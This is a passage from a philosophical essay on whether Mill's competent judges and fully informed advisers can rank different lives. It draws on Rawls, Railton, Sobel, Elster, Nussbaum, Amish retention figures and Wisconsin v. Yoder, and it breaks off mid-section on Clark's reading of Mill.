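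Rawls presents the principle as a psychological claim, calling it a "principle of motivation" and a law about how desires change. As a child's abilities grow, she comes to prefer activities that use them, and simpler ones begin to bore her. Rawls thinks natural selection probably favoured creatures like this, but he says that such an explanation would not justify the trait. The claim about value comes from his separate definition of a person's good, which depends on the plan of life she would choose with full awareness of the relevant facts and after careful thought. If most people enjoy using their developed abilities, most would choose plans that develop those abilities, and developing them is therefore good for those people.

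To show that his definition of the good does not depend on the Aristotelian Principle, Rawls imagines an intelligent man who earns his living by solving difficult mathematical problems but whose only pleasure is counting blades of grass in park squares and on trimmed lawns. Rawls would first look for another explanation, such as a neurotic fear of company. But if this is the man's nature and nothing can change it, then counting grass is his good. A perfectionist would say that the man is wasting a fine mind, but Rawls has no grounds for saying that the waste makes his life worse for him.

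With this principle, Rawls also says less than Mill did about which abilities matter. He arranges activities in chains, where each activity uses all the skills of the one below it and more. Translating a novel, for example, uses every skill needed to translate a menu, and many others. People tend to move up whatever chains they have entered, but the principle gives no guidance on which to enter. Gardening and translating each use skills the other does not, so neither ranks above the other. Ruth could satisfy the principle by breeding roses. Bentham could accept it too, since players of push-pin might invent harder rules, and Rawls observes that even games and pastimes develop their intricacies "almost without end".

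Rawls explains why people stop improving a skill. Talent has a limit, while practice can keep getting harder, so everyone reaches a point where more skill would not be worth the effort. Perhaps Ruth had reached that point at forty-five. This explains why a translator might stop improving, but not why she would give up translating and be content with television. Rawls allows that other inclinations can override the tendency, but he expects it to be fairly strong, so a large number of people as content as Ruth would count against his view.

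Rawls's account of self-respect is also a successor to Mill's "sense of dignity". He thinks people find it hard to believe their plans are worth carrying out if those plans make no interesting use of their abilities. They also need people they respect to appreciate what they do. But he makes this relative to each person's own gifts, says that the absolute level of achievement is irrelevant, and rejects perfection as a standard for politics. On this view, a village bell-ringers' club can support its members' self-respect as well as an academy supports a scholar's.

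### Brandt, Griffin and Railton

Shemmer (2011), in *Full Information, Well-Being, and Reasonable Desires*, shows why definitions of a person's good in terms of desire became more elaborate. On the simplest definition, a thing is good for someone if she wants it, but she may want a drug without knowing its long-term effects. For her desires to define her good, she therefore needs relevant information and the capacity to understand it. She may also need experience, because she cannot learn from a description of two films how each would affect her. She also has to reason well about how to get what she wants.

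In *A Theory of the Good and the Right* (1979), Richard Brandt proposed testing desires by "cognitive psychotherapy", in which a person repeatedly and vividly brings the relevant available information to mind at the right moments, without anyone telling her what to value. A desire is rational if it would survive this treatment, and Brandt proposed using "good" for what a person would rationally want. Suppose Ruth craves television because her parents could not afford a set. Her craving is irrational if it would fade once she had often and vividly reminded herself that she can now watch whenever she likes. Otherwise it is rational, even if television is considered a low pleasure.

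In *Well-Being* (1986), James Griffin defined a person's good as the fulfilment of the desires she would have if she appreciated the true nature of their objects. According to Shemmer, Griffin also held that it is reasonable to desire only what is desirable or good. If so, an informed Clara wants to translate because she sees what is good about translating, and her desire is evidence of its value. Griffin then needs an account of what is good that doesn't depend on desire. Desire theories were meant to make such an account unnecessary.

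What a person would want for herself if she were fully informed may not be good for her as she is. In Shemmer's example, the informed version of an uneducated labourer has learned mathematics and loves proving theorems. He would like to spend the evening on a hard problem, but this hardly shows that the problem would be good for the labourer. Railton (1986), in *Moral Realism*, therefore makes the informed self an adviser. He imagines A+, a version of a person A who has complete and vivid knowledge of himself and his surroundings and reasons faultlessly about means and ends. He then asks what A+ would want A to want if A+ were about to find himself in A's position.

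Railton's example is Lonnie, a traveller who feels ill abroad and craves a glass of milk, not realising that he is dehydrated. Lonnie-Plus, his fully informed self, knows this, and knows that milk would make him worse and clear liquids would help. So Lonnie-Plus would want Lonnie to want clear liquids, even though Lonnie would find them distasteful. For Railton, a person's good is roughly what he would advise himself to pursue if he fully understood his own situation.

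Railton thinks that facts about Lonnie's body, tastes and circumstances, rather than the adviser's wish, make the liquids good for Lonnie. The same facts explain why the adviser would recommend them. His theory is therefore closer to the evidential reading of Mill than Sobel's summary of the tradition suggests. Railton also expects people's interests to be alike to the extent that the underlying facts about them are. This gives Mill's panel a modest role, since Clara's experience is evidence about what would be good for Ruth to the extent that the sisters resemble each other.

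The theory does not guarantee that anyone's good includes the higher faculties. Railton accepts that some people may be so constituted that they need "not-very-appetizing things" to flourish. He thinks we can call a philistine's pleasures aesthetically worthless but should not conclude that they are bad for the philistine.

### Whether one mind can know two lives

These theories assume that a person could be fully informed about very different lives. Sobel (1994), in *Full Information Accounts of Well-Being*, concluded that the whole approach was "unworkable".

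Marian is eighteen and has two offers. A small religious house would train her to read ancient manuscripts. She would live there in near silence, learn Greek and Syriac, and never fall in love or travel. Her aunt has offered her work at a seaside guesthouse, where she would be busy and sociable, marry someone from the town, and never in forty years ask whether she was living well. We can assume she would be glad of whichever life she led.

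1. To rank the two lives, Marian's adviser must know what each would be like for Marian.
2. Nobody can fully know what some lives are like without living them.
3. Living one life can make a person unable to live another as she would have lived it without that experience.
4. So the adviser cannot learn what both lives are like by living first one and then the other.
5. If she forgets each life before starting the next, she must recover her memories to compare them, and she may then be unable to judge fairly what she remembers.

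If the adviser spends forty years with the manuscripts and then moves to the guesthouse, she brings a habit of examining everything, and she cannot drop the habit by deciding to. She learns what the guesthouse is like for a retired scholar. If she lives the two lives in the opposite order, she enters the religious house remembering a husband and the sea, and misses both in the silence. The eighteen-year-old would have had neither to miss. In Sobel's much smaller example of the same problem, someone who has had many first kisses cannot experience another as a person does who has never kissed anyone.

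Wiping the adviser's memory between the two lives lets her experience each one fresh. But when both sets of memories return, she has to use some set of tastes to compare the lives. If she uses the scholar's, she will remember the guesthouse as forty years of chatter. If she uses the tastes she had at the guesthouse, she will remember being delighted by a line of Syriac and will not understand why it delighted her. Mixing the two would make her a third person, with different tastes from both.

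Connie Rosati reached a similar conclusion in *Persons, Perspectives, and Full Information Accounts of the Good* (1995). Reviewing the article, Norlin (1995) explains that eating liquorice ice cream instead of peach does not alter a person's tastes, but choosing whether to become attentive to other people's feelings or stubbornly blind to them also means choosing which sensibilities to develop and which to suppress. To appreciate both lives fully, Rosati argues, the adviser would have to change so completely from one to the other that no settled personality remained to prefer either. Norlin replies that Rosati shows only that such an adviser is very puzzling to imagine, not that one is impossible.

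A defender could also reject step 2, on the grounds that people learn a good deal about lives they have not led from friends, novels and short trials. Marian could sensibly choose a career on that evidence. But it may not be enough for a theory that *defines* her good as whatever her adviser would prefer, because the adviser must then be right about every detail that could change her preference.

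Sobel had three further objections, which crazy88 (a contributor to the online forum LessWrong) and a co-author summarise. First, a person's outlook changes with age, so she has many possible advisers, who may disagree. Second, remembering so many lives might drive the adviser mad. Stipulating that she stays sane may not help, because anyone who could survive the process might be too unlike Marian to speak for her. Third, an adviser used to perfect knowledge might think Marian's limited life not worth living, just as people may judge life after a brain injury too harshly by comparing it with the life before. This worry resembles the complaint that Socrates is a poor judge of a fool's happiness, but here all of us are in the fool's position.

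### Why a better-informed wish should count

Even if a perfect adviser is possible, Marian may not care what the adviser wants. Rosati argues that a person's good must connect with what that person cares about. The adviser has to feel for Marian's friends to understand how her blunt remarks hurt them. If Marian has little sympathy, the wishes of a sympathetic adviser may not matter to her. Norlin compares her to someone who hates chocolate and learns that an imaginary, chocolate-obsessed version of herself would order the chocolate pie.

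In *Integrity, the Self, and Desire-Based Accounts of the Good*, Robert Noggle likewise requires that the ends by which we judge how well a person's life has gone not be completely alien to her own. This requirement makes any argument for developing people's faculties harder to defend, because an undeveloped person may care little for what she would value after developing them.

Zhuang (2025), in *An Objection to Railton's Full-Information Analysis of Non-Moral Value*, presses the point with the example of David, a traveller who is miserable abroad and does not know about a music festival near his apartment. With full information, David might become a music lover and want his actual self to go. But if the actual David has no feeling for music, Zhuang finds it counterintuitive to say that going would be good for him. Railton can partly answer this, because his adviser considers what would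 be good for someone in David's actual condition, which includes his ability to acquire new tastes. The adviser has no reason to send David if he would be bored at this festival and every later one, but boredom at the first concert matters much less if he would come to love music after three. Sobel observes that parents reason this way when they tell a child to try something because she might like it.

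That answer works for ice cream, and probably for concerts, because the person who comes to like them remains much the same. It is less convincing when the change would replace most of what someone cares about. Gerald Beaulieu, in *The normative authority of our fully informed judgments*, helps with some of these cases by counting a person's ideals among her present motives. If Marian already wishes she were kinder, a sympathetic adviser represents a motive she already has, but Beaulieu's point does not apply if she has no such wish.

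Shemmer also points out that the adviser in the advice model could be fully informed and reason soundly about means without wishing the actual person well. The adviser might, out of spite, want Marian to work hard. Requiring the adviser to be benevolent would fix this but make the theory circular, because benevolence means wanting someone's well-being, which the theory was supposed to explain.

Don Loeb, in *Full-Information Theories of Individual Good* (1995), doubted that more information makes a desire more authoritative. Facts can change what a person wants without correcting any mistake. Suppose Clara learned, in vivid detail, how every reader of her translations had skipped passages, dozed off or misunderstood them. She might never want to translate again, even though she had never believed her readers were attentive. A theory could count only the information available in a person's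 own time, as Brandt's did, but Loeb thought this made her good depend too much on the state of science in her lifetime.

David Enoch argued in 2005 that idealising the judge undermines the theory that her desires make things good for her. We replace the battery in a watch because the watch is supposed to track a time that does not depend on it. If the watch made it noon by showing noon, any reading would be right, and a new battery would be no improvement. Similarly, if a person's desires make things good for her, there seems to be no reason to improve the desires first. Anyone who insists on an informed judge apparently thinks there is something for the judge to get right. This is the dispute between the constitutive and evidential readings of Mill's panel, now applied to a single adviser.

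Sobel defends informed-preference theories against Enoch by answering that there is something to get right, namely what each option would be like, which is not yet a fact about which option is better. A company testing which flavour of ice cream someone likes best has her clean her palate between samples so that she tastes each one accurately, and it need not have a winner in mind. A desire based on a false picture of an option is, in a sense, a desire for something else. Sobel says the judge needs what Sidgwick called a "perfect forecast, emotional as well as intellectual".

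His answer seems right about mistakes. If Ruth retired because she pictured long conversations in the garden, and the neighbours are always out, she did not want the retirement she got. But his answer does not justify including information that changes desires in some way other than by improving the forecast, so he partly concedes Loeb's point. It also depends heavily on whether a perfect forecast is possible. Sobel admits that the justification fails if the idealised judge cannot have one, and in 1994 he had argued that nobody could have one for every life.

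### Experiences that change what a person values

L. A. Paul, in *Transformative Experience* (2014), raised a similar problem for ordinary decisions. She calls an experience *epistemically* transformative if a person learns something from it that she could not have learned otherwise, as when she tastes a new kind of fruit. It is *personally* transformative if it changes her point of view and what she most cares about. Having a first child can be both, because the prospective parent cannot know what it will be like for her and may afterwards care about different things.

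Paul's best-known example is an offer to become a vampire. All your friends have accepted, and they tell you that it is wonderful and that no human being could understand. They seem to qualify as Mill's competent judges, since they have all lived both as humans and as vampires, and their verdict is unanimous. But becoming vampires may simply have made them like being vampires. Mill could exclude them on the ground that they are no longer equally capable of enjoying human life, but this would also exclude many people whose education has profoundly changed what they enjoy.

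Marian is in the same position. The invented scores below show how each of her possible later selves would rate the two lives out of ten.

| Who is judging | The manuscripts | The guesthouse |
|---|---|---|
| Marian after forty years as a scholar | 9 | 3 |
| Marian after forty years at the guesthouse | 2 | 8 |

Each later self endorses her own life. If we rate each life by the desires Marian would have while living it, the manuscript life scores 9 and the guesthouse life 8. Yet the Marian who works at the guesthouse rates her own life 8 and the manuscript life 2, so if her preference settles which is better for her, the guesthouse life is better. Krister Bykvist argues in *Well-Being and Changing Preferences* that anyone who says both that desires determine what is good for a person and that preferences determine what is better for her risks incoherence. He would give up the idea that a preference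 between two lives settles which is better. That removes the contradiction, but it also removes the judge's authority, because the comparison of 9 with 8 is not anyone's preference. The comparison also assumes that both later selves use the same scale.

Paul suggests that a person can choose such an experience to discover what it is like and who she will become. Marian might reasonably choose this way. But she could choose the guesthouse out of curiosity as easily as the manuscripts, and curiosity does not help her judge which life would be better.

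### How much of the judge's authority survives

Mill said there could be "no appeal" from the verdict of the competent judges. Defenders of informed preference have three main replies to the objections of the 1990s, and each reply limits Mill's claim.

Defenders of the test can ask for less than full information. Norlin points out that Rosati's arguments apply only if the adviser must know everything about her options. Someone who knew all that she was capable of knowing would be a possible judge, and he thinks Rosati might accept such a theory. Rosati herself describes "ordinary optimal conditions", in which a person is free from emotional distress and aware of the available information. Marian could spend a month in each place and talk to people who had left. This would rule out many mistakes, and it might well be enough for choosing between lives that differ less than these two. Mill's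 best witnesses, adults who learned to read or took up music late, are judges of this kind. But their verdict can be challenged whenever somebody learns more, so Mill can claim only that no better judge is available at present.

Another reply is to appoint several advisers. In considering how an AI might find out what people value, crazy88 and a co-author describe a parliament of versions of one person, developed from different starting times and along different paths, who vote and trade with each other. No member has to live two incompatible lives, so the problems about memory disappear, and voting lets members who disagree reach a decision. This is Mill's panel again, but all its members are versions of the same woman, so its verdict on Ruth would no longer depend on Clara's tastes.

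But no member knows every life, and the result depends on who gets a seat. A parliament of three scholars and two guesthouse workers would vote for the manuscripts, and replacing one scholar with a guesthouse worker would reverse the decision. Its proponents accept this kind of imperfection because they offer the parliament as a way of finding out what a person values, not as a definition of it. A fallible parliament can still be useful on the evidential reading of Mill, but on the constitutive reading, whoever allotted the seats would decide what was good for Marian.

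The remaining reply is to accept that some lives cannot be ranked. Railton allows that an adviser might find several sets of wants equally appealing, and says that the idea of a person's good would then be "just pluralistic". Rawls similarly thinks that the principles of rational choice leave a group of plans, each better than any plan outside the group but none better than another within it. He then lets the person choose carefully among them, but this will not help if each choice would produce a self who endorses it.

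Lives that cannot be ranked need not be equally good. If Marian's two lives were exactly equal, a slightly more comfortable bed at the guesthouse would make that life the better one, but so small an improvement seems unlikely to do that. On this view, Mill's judges keep their authority wherever all the advisers agree. Both of Marian's later selves might agree that either life is better than forty years spent alone in front of a television. Where they disagree, there is no verdict. A welfarist then has reason to keep Marian from the lives that both selves reject, but no reason based on her own good to send her to the manuscripts instead of the guesthouse.

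## Preferences shaped by circumstance, from the 1980s

Whichever life Marian chose would give her the tastes she judged it by. In the 1980s the Norwegian social theorist Jon Elster and the Indian economist Amartya Sen argued that anyone who relies on people's preferences must ask how those preferences arose. They were thinking mainly of people content with too little, but their argument also casts doubt on Mill's judges, who had to learn to love the higher pleasures.

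### Three grounds for discounting a preference

In La Fontaine's version of the fable, a starving fox sees ripe grapes that he cannot reach and declares them too green. Elster, in *Sour Grapes* (1983), uses the fox to raise a problem for utilitarians. If only the satisfaction of wants matters, keeping the grapes from the fox does him no harm, since he thinks they are sour. But he thinks so only because he is convinced he cannot have them, so his opinion can hardly justify keeping them from him.

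Elster calls preferences like the fox's adaptive, and he discounts them because of their cause. Nussbaum's *Women and Human Development* explains that, in his view, an adaptive preference forms without the person's control or awareness. This excludes the preferences of people who deliberately train themselves to want less or who change their minds through experience. Elster thinks that changes due to learning usually last, whereas someone with adaptive preferences may like the city while she lives there and the country once she has moved. He adds that if a person is free either to do something or not to do it, necessity cannot have shaped her wish to do it.

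Martha Nussbaum, an American philosopher, thinks this condemns too much. As a child she wanted to be the best opera singer in the world, and like most people with such ambitions, she adjusted to what she could achieve. Her change of mind resembled the fox's, but she does not think it was a misfortune.

Sen decides whether to discount a preference by looking at what it is about. In 1944, a year after famine struck Bengal, a public health institute surveyed people living near Calcutta. Among widowers, 45.6 per cent described their health as ill or indifferent, compared with only 2.5 per cent of widows, although widows were usually in worse health and less well fed. Nussbaum, who reports the survey, quotes Sen's conclusion that "the utilitarian calculus gives sanctity to that distortion". Some widows may have felt ill but seen no point in complaining, but a government relying on such answers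 would still have sent its doctors to the wrong people. Sen's own standard, as Nussbaum puts it in *Capabilities as Fundamental Entitlements*, is what people are actually able to do and to be.

Nussbaum goes further than Sen by listing central capabilities, which are things everyone should be able to do or be, such as being healthy, being literate and having political liberty. When a society chooses its basic principles, a preference for doing without an item on the list does not count if it comes from habit, though an equally habitual preference for having the item does. One of Nussbaum's examples is Jayamma, who worked at an Indian brick kiln where women earned less than men for heavier work, and who did not think of protesting. Another is severely malnourished women in Andhra Pradesh whose village had no reliable clean water. They did not consider themselves malnourished until a government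 programme taught them about health. Afterwards they demanded clean water and electricity, and told Nussbaum that they were now cleaner.

An informed-preference theorist could explain the change in the village without any list, by saying that the women had known no other way to live and wanted one when they learned of it. This explanation fits Jayamma less well, because she knew that the kiln treated men and women differently. According to Nussbaum, she lacked the idea that the difference wronged her, and lacking that idea is not simply lacking a fact.

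### Cultivated taste as an adaptation

Clara did not choose to love foreign novels either. Suppose her parents read to her every evening, her teachers praised her French, and people are impressed when she tells them what she does. She has also spent twenty-five years on translation, and if she decided that Ruth's life was better, she would have to think of much of that effort as wasted. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein, whom Nussbaum discusses, cites studies in which people valued an item more when they owned it than when they could only buy it. People may value their accomplishments the same way.

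Nussbaum also observes that privileged people who are used to being looked after may complain unusually loudly when the care stops. She has the Bengal widowers in mind, but the remark could apply to Clara's pain at a clumsy sentence. Mill took such dissatisfaction as a sign of greater capacities, but it may also reflect what a person is used to.

Cultivated people can have sour grapes too. A scholar who grows restless whenever he spends an afternoon in the garden, and concludes that gardens are dull, is dismissing a pleasure he is unable to enjoy. Mill's test would disqualify him as a judge because he cannot appreciate both of the pleasures being compared, but he would probably still consider himself qualified.

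None of this shows that Clara is wrong about novels. Most people believe that seven eights are fifty-six because a teacher told them so, and they are right. A taste becomes suspect if the same upbringing would have produced it whether or not the activity was worthwhile. Clara's teachers might have trained her to admire whatever their own teachers admired. But praise alone would probably not have kept her interested for twenty-five years in something that gave her nothing else.

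### The search for a neutral test

Mill needs a way to tell education from distortion, and the bridge argument requires one that does not assume the educated life is better. Elster's emphasis on hidden causes does not supply it, because few people know how they came to like what they like, and the test would discredit most tastes, high and low. If people need only endorse their tastes on reflection, Clara passes, but so might a wife whose upbringing taught her to endorse obedience, the case Mill described in *The Subjection of Women*.

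Bovens (1992), in *Sour Grapes and Character Planning*, argues that people who deliberately reshape their desires end up with coherent preferences, while those with sour grapes do not. The fox presumably still likes ripe grapes, so his contempt for this bunch does not fit his other tastes. Checking for coherence is useful for catching a hurried rationalisation, but a thorough upbringing can make all of a person's preferences agree. For example, Jayamma's acceptance of her wages was consistent with her acceptance of a husband who spent his earnings on himself.

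Elster's condition about freedom is easier to apply. Clara has enough money to stop working, so necessity does not explain her wish to continue. But Ruth is equally free to return to work, so both sisters meet the condition, and it gives no reason to favor either.

Nussbaum relies partly on the fact that these preferences change in only one direction. Women who have learned to read do not wish to become illiterate again, and the women of Andhra Pradesh would not go back to living as they did. She writes that "none of these stories could plausibly be told in reverse". This is good evidence about literacy and clean water, but as a general test it cannot distinguish people who have learned something from people who have lost a capacity. Ruth does not want to go back to translating either, and Mill would say that her capacity for it has died.

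Nussbaum also considers women who give up jobs for traditional lives at home, or who return to wearing the veil. She replies that they have changed how they live without wishing to take the choice away from others. For example, Hamida Khala, a Pakistani woman, regretted giving up the veil but strongly opposed a law that would have made every woman wear one. This reply supports Nussbaum's list, which protects what people are able to do and leaves them free not to do it. It gives less support to the bridge argument, which concerns the *exercise* of the faculties, because Ruth might oppose any attempt to close the libraries and still never borrow a book.

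Another way to assess a change of taste is to ask what the person can no longer enjoy. A woman who learns to read at forty can usually still enjoy the songs and conversation she enjoyed before, so she has gained a pleasure without losing any, whereas the fox has only lost one. This test is nearly neutral, and it resembles Mill's rule that a judge must be able to enjoy both pleasures. But it gives a clear answer only in easy cases. If Clara's training taught her to enjoy Flaubert but spoiled pulp thrillers for her, somebody has to decide whether the exchange was a good one.

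Nussbaum doubts that any neutral procedure will be enough. She criticises Brandt's "cognitive psychotherapy" because he expected repeated exposure to facts to remove culturally implanted attitudes, such as contempt for refuse collectors. A child whom nobody had taught might lack that contempt but, Nussbaum points out, might also lack an aversion to cruelty or a passion for justice. If Brandt's method removed everything people learn from their culture, Clara's love of novels would go as well. If he keeps some of it, he needs a reason for his choice, and Nussbaum thinks he was relying on liberal values without admitting it. She prefers to state her values openly, which is reasonable for someone drafting a constitution, but a welfarist who accepts her list has already accepted much of what the bridge argument was supposed to prove.

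### Amish young people

The Amish are a Christian group whose members in North America travel by horse and buggy and live apart from the surrounding society. They baptise only people old enough to decide for themselves, so young people raised Amish formally choose whether to keep that way of life, after some opportunity to see another. Elizabethtown College's *Amish Population Profile 2026* puts the Amish population at 421,200 and reports that 85 per cent or more of Amish children join the church as young adults.

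Rumspringa, or "running around", is the period before baptism. It typically begins at sixteen, when Amish young people join a youth group that meets weekly, according to Amish America's *Can Amish leave and come back?* Some buy cars, go to the cinema or drink in nearby towns. But according to Elizabethtown College's *Rumspringa*, many keep to traditional behaviour throughout, and most of the forces in Amish life "funnel them toward church membership". Some Amish groups suppress the practice.

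Leaving the Amish was once much more common. In *Key Decisions in the Lives of the Old Order Amish*, Greksa and Korbin (2002) used a 1993 church directory to trace people born in one Ohio settlement.

| Born | Men who left | Women who left |
|---|---|---|
| 1928–1937 | 32.6% | 30.3% |
| 1938–1947 | 16.5% | 18.3% |
| 1948–1957 | 13.1% | 9.0% |
| 1958–1967 | 4.9% | 4.9% |

The decline is surprising because contact with outsiders was growing as men left farming for factories and building sites. Greksa and Korbin suggest that young people may now be better able to weigh the two ways of life, and that most prefer their own. If so, those who stay are becoming better judges. Hickey's less flattering explanation, in *The Retention of Young People by the Quakers and the Amish*, is that the outside world has changed so much that someone with eight years of schooling is less and less equipped to live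 in it, which makes leaving harder than it used to be.

Hickey's explanation fits the differences between Amish groups in Ohio. In 2005 the very conservative Andy Weaver Amish kept 97 per cent of their children, the Old Order 86 per cent and the more liberal New Order 60 per cent. If familiarity with the outside world made people stay, the New Order should have kept the most. But other things besides preparation for life outside affect these rates. The strictest groups teach that those who leave will go to hell, and some New Order children leave for other churches with their families' tacit approval.

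People who decline baptism also see less of their families and get less help from them. Those who leave after baptism face shunning, which may cut them off completely. In one very strict group, according to The Vindicator's *Amish youths rebel but return*, a family lays a place at every meal for a child who has moved out. Greksa and Korbin found that when the eldest child had left, at least one younger child also left in 60.4 per cent of families, compared with 15.1 per cent when the eldest had stayed. An older sibling outside can offer information and support, though children of the same parents may also share reasons for leaving.

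Very few people move in the other direction. In a Penn State interview, the demographer Cory Anderson says that he and a colleague found only 154 outsiders who had joined in seventy or eighty years. Amish America reports in *Only 154 People Have Joined the Amish in Nearly a Century* that many of them later left. This counts against Amish life by Nussbaum's test of direction, but almost none of the outsiders who stayed away had ever tried it, and the Amish rarely seek converts. Language is probably another barrier, since twenty-four of the 154 had joined a small network of churches in Maine that hold services in English. Whether raised Amish or not, nearly everyone stays that way, as one would expect if upbringing mostly determines the choice.

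Rumspringa probably does not produce competent judges. A young man who spends his Saturdays in town after sixteen years in an Amish home learns what a car and a cinema are like, but not whether he would enjoy studying physics or translating novels, because those pleasures require years of preparation. He mostly samples the outside world's lower pleasures, and if he decides that they are not worth giving up his family and his faith, Mill might well agree.

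A professor who visits a farm for a summer is no better placed to judge. He cannot share the faith that gives the work much of its meaning, and he may never learn to enjoy ploughing. It is also unclear which life uses the higher faculties more, since Mill counted moral sentiment among them and Amish parents work hard to cultivate it.

### Wisconsin v. Yoder

In 1968, as Johnson-Weiner recounts in *Yoder in the 21st Century*, a Wisconsin school board charged three Amish fathers with breaking a law that required children to attend school until sixteen. The fathers had withdrawn Frieda Yoder and Barbara Miller, both fifteen, and Vernon Yutzy, fourteen, after the eighth grade. A court fined each father five dollars. In *Wisconsin v. Yoder* (1972), the U.S. Supreme Court upheld a state ruling in the fathers' favour, on grounds of religious freedom.

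Both sides understood that people acquire the tastes of a way of life in adolescence. Chief Justice Warren Burger, who wrote the main opinion, explained that Amish children of this age "must learn to enjoy physical labor" and take on Amish attitudes. High school would teach them to value competition and worldly success instead. An expert witness, John Hostetler, testified that compulsory attendance could cause the children great psychological harm and would ultimately destroy the community. Hostetler and Huntington write in *Children in Amish Society* (1971) that some parents had gone to jail rather than let others train their children "for a way of life not of their choosing", where "their" evidently refers to the parents.

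Burger considered the argument that the exemption might deprive children of an "intelligent choice" between the two ways of life, and replied that one could say the same of any church school. He also thought that if the state could insist on two more years of school, it would largely influence, or even determine, the child's religious future. This is a strong point against the view that school is neutral, but it does not make the two influences equal. A pupil at a public high school would still go home every evening to an Amish family, while a child who left at fourteen would have no comparable contact with the outside world.

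Justice Byron White joined the majority but found the question close. He noted that some Amish children might want to become ballet dancers or nuclear physicists, and he thought the state had a legitimate interest in giving them an option besides the life they had known. Justice William O. Douglas dissented in part because nobody had asked two of the three children what they wanted. The third, Frieda, had testified that her own religion was her only reason for leaving school, so he agreed with the judgment in her father's case. He wanted the courts to hear Barbara and Vernon before deciding the other two cases. Burger answered that the children were not parties to the case, and that the state had never claimed their parents were keeping them out of school against their will.

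Douglas was right that a fifteen-year-old like Frieda has opinions about her own future that deserve a hearing, but a hearing would not have made her a competent judge. She had attended a public school for younger children but never a high school, so her testimony was good evidence of what she wanted and very little evidence of which life was better. Douglas assumed an answer to that question himself. He called the outside world "new and amazing", and warned that a child with a shortened education might have a life that was "stunted and deformed".

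Hickey says that nobody can tell how much the limit on schooling keeps people in the church, because there is no comparison group of Amish people who went to high school. Wang (2015) comes close to finding one. The authorities applied the attendance laws differently to Amish people born before 1958 and those born later, and Wang estimates that the exemption reduced average Amish schooling by 10 to 13 months and lowered hourly wages. In the Ohio settlement, people born from 1958 onwards were much less likely to leave than those born in the decade before, which is what we would expect if schooling made leaving easier. But the rate of leaving had already been falling for decades, so the exemption can explain at most part of the decline.

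### Conditions for a fair upbringing

An upbringing that produced competent judges of two ways of life would have to meet conditions like these, whether parents, a church, a state or a machine provided it.

1. The children learn the skills that each life requires, well enough to enjoy using them.
2. They live each way for long enough to get over the novelty and the early frustrations.
3. They can choose either life, and later change their minds, without losing their family or their livelihood.
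4. Their teachers do not hide the alternatives, and do not decide afterwards whose answers count.
5. Someone asks all of them which life they prefer, including those who leave.

Amish upbringing gives young people a real decision, but for most of them it does not meet the first three conditions. An ordinary suburban upbringing does no better, since it does not teach people to farm with horses or let them try life in a close religious community. By this standard hardly anyone is a competent judge between the two, so the choices of the 85 per cent who stay Amish and of the millions who never think of joining are both weak evidence about which life is better.

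Many Amish parents would reject the demand that children try both lives. They could say that a faith a child practises on trial, alongside its rival, is not the faith they hold, and that baptism means little if people can leave without consequence. Sobel's objection to fully informed advisers also applies, because a girl who spends five years in each community learns what it is like to move between them, which is different from growing up in either. These objections suggest that for some pairs of lives there may be no good judges, but they do not show that an upbringing without alternatives produces good ones.

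Nussbaum would accept most of the conditions but deny that they are neutral. She thinks people judge more reliably when they are free from intimidation, secure against desperate want and able to learn about the world, and she openly treats these conditions as values. A fair upbringing would also give children constant practice in comparing and choosing, which Mill counted in *On Liberty* among the powers that make a person fully human. People raised this way might therefore favour lives that leave room for deliberation because they are used to deliberating. This bias would count against a life of unquestioning obedience, but not obviously against a life of farming. Some of them might still ask for baptism, and their choice would be better evidence for Amish life than any retention rate.

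## Perfectionist readings of Mill and what the argument can support

Suppose a fair upbringing did produce people who had learned the skills of both lives, and nearly all of them preferred a life like Clara's. What their preference showed would still depend on what a good life consists in. The philosopher David Brink finds three rival accounts of this in Mill's writings.

### Pleasure, informed desire and the exercise of capacities

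Brink sets out the three accounts in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on Mill. When Mill introduces the utilitarian standard, he defines happiness as pleasure and the absence of pain, which is hedonism. When he explains what makes one pleasure higher than another, he appeals to the preferences of judges acquainted with both, which suggests that a person's good is the satisfaction of her informed desires. In *On Liberty*, he bases utility on "the permanent interests of man as a progressive being", which suggests that happiness consists in exercising the higher capacities.

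In most months these accounts agree about Clara. She enjoys translating, would choose it if she knew the alternatives well, and exercises her powers in doing it. They disagree when she has a bad winter and hates every page. A hedonist will think her life is going badly, while a perfectionist will think that something important in it is going as well as ever.

Brink distinguishes two uses of the word "pleasure" to decide which account fits Mill best. A subjective pleasure is a feeling, while an objective pleasure is an activity that can produce such feelings, as when someone says that surfing is her greatest pleasure. If Mill's higher pleasures are feelings, Clara's life is better because of how translating feels to her, but if they are activities, it is better because of the translating itself.

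Brink thinks the text favours reading Mill's higher pleasures as activities. Mill refers to a person's pleasures as "indulgences", and the judges prefer a "manner of existence" that employs their higher faculties. Mill also says that the pleasures earlier utilitarians had praised for their effects are better in themselves, and Brink takes these pleasures to be pursuits such as reading and writing poetry. A traditional hedonist values activities only for the feelings they produce, and so cannot agree that such pursuits are better in themselves.

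Brink concludes that the judges' preference is evidence of what is good, that higher pleasures are activities, and that happiness consists in exercising the higher capacities. One could instead reconcile the accounts by saying that higher activities are good because the judges prefer them, but Brink, like Green, thinks Mill's appeal to dignity rules out this constitutive reading. On Brink's view, Mill is a perfectionist about welfare. Mill can still hold that nothing matters except how well people's lives go, because Clara's life going well consists mostly in exercising her higher capacities.

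*Mill's Metaethical Non-cognitivism* (2017) finds serious difficulties both in reading the judges' preference as evidence that a life is better and in reading it as what makes the life better. It proposes a third, psychological reading as part of its argument that Mill did not think value judgements state facts. If he did not, it is hard to see what the preference could be evidence of.

In an earlier article, *Mill's Deliberative Utilitarianism* (1992), Brink held that the "dominant component" of happiness is the exercise of rational capacities. He later drew support from *A System of Logic*, where Mill connects moral responsibility with the ability to assess one's own desires and act on the assessment. Brink thinks that this ability makes people progressive beings and that their happiness should reflect the sort of beings they are. The argument gives Mill a strong defence of liberty, since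 people need freedom to act on their own deliberation. But people also sleep for a third of their lives, and nobody thinks that happiness consists mainly in sleep, so Brink needs a further reason for choosing deliberation.

Because he emphasizes deliberation, his view is also more favorable to Ruth than it first appears. She thought hard before she retired, she runs her own household, and she could change her mind tomorrow. Most of what she has given up is skill in languages and music. A wife who had read widely but never made her own decisions would be worse off by this standard.

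The main drawback of Brink's reading is that it treats Mill's definition of happiness as misleading, although Mill offered it to clear up misunderstandings. Brink accepts that perhaps no reading can make Mill fully consistent. Mill's own life raises another difficulty. In the winter of his crisis, he was miserable even though he was using his reason intensely. If happiness consists chiefly in the exercise of rational capacities, he should have been fairly happy.

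### Clark's trained sensibilities

Clark has an answer to this, because he derives Mill's perfectionism from the *Autobiography* and puts capacities for feeling at its centre. Mill's upbringing had neglected his capacities for love and poetry, which are capacities to be affected by things, and a person can reason very well without them.

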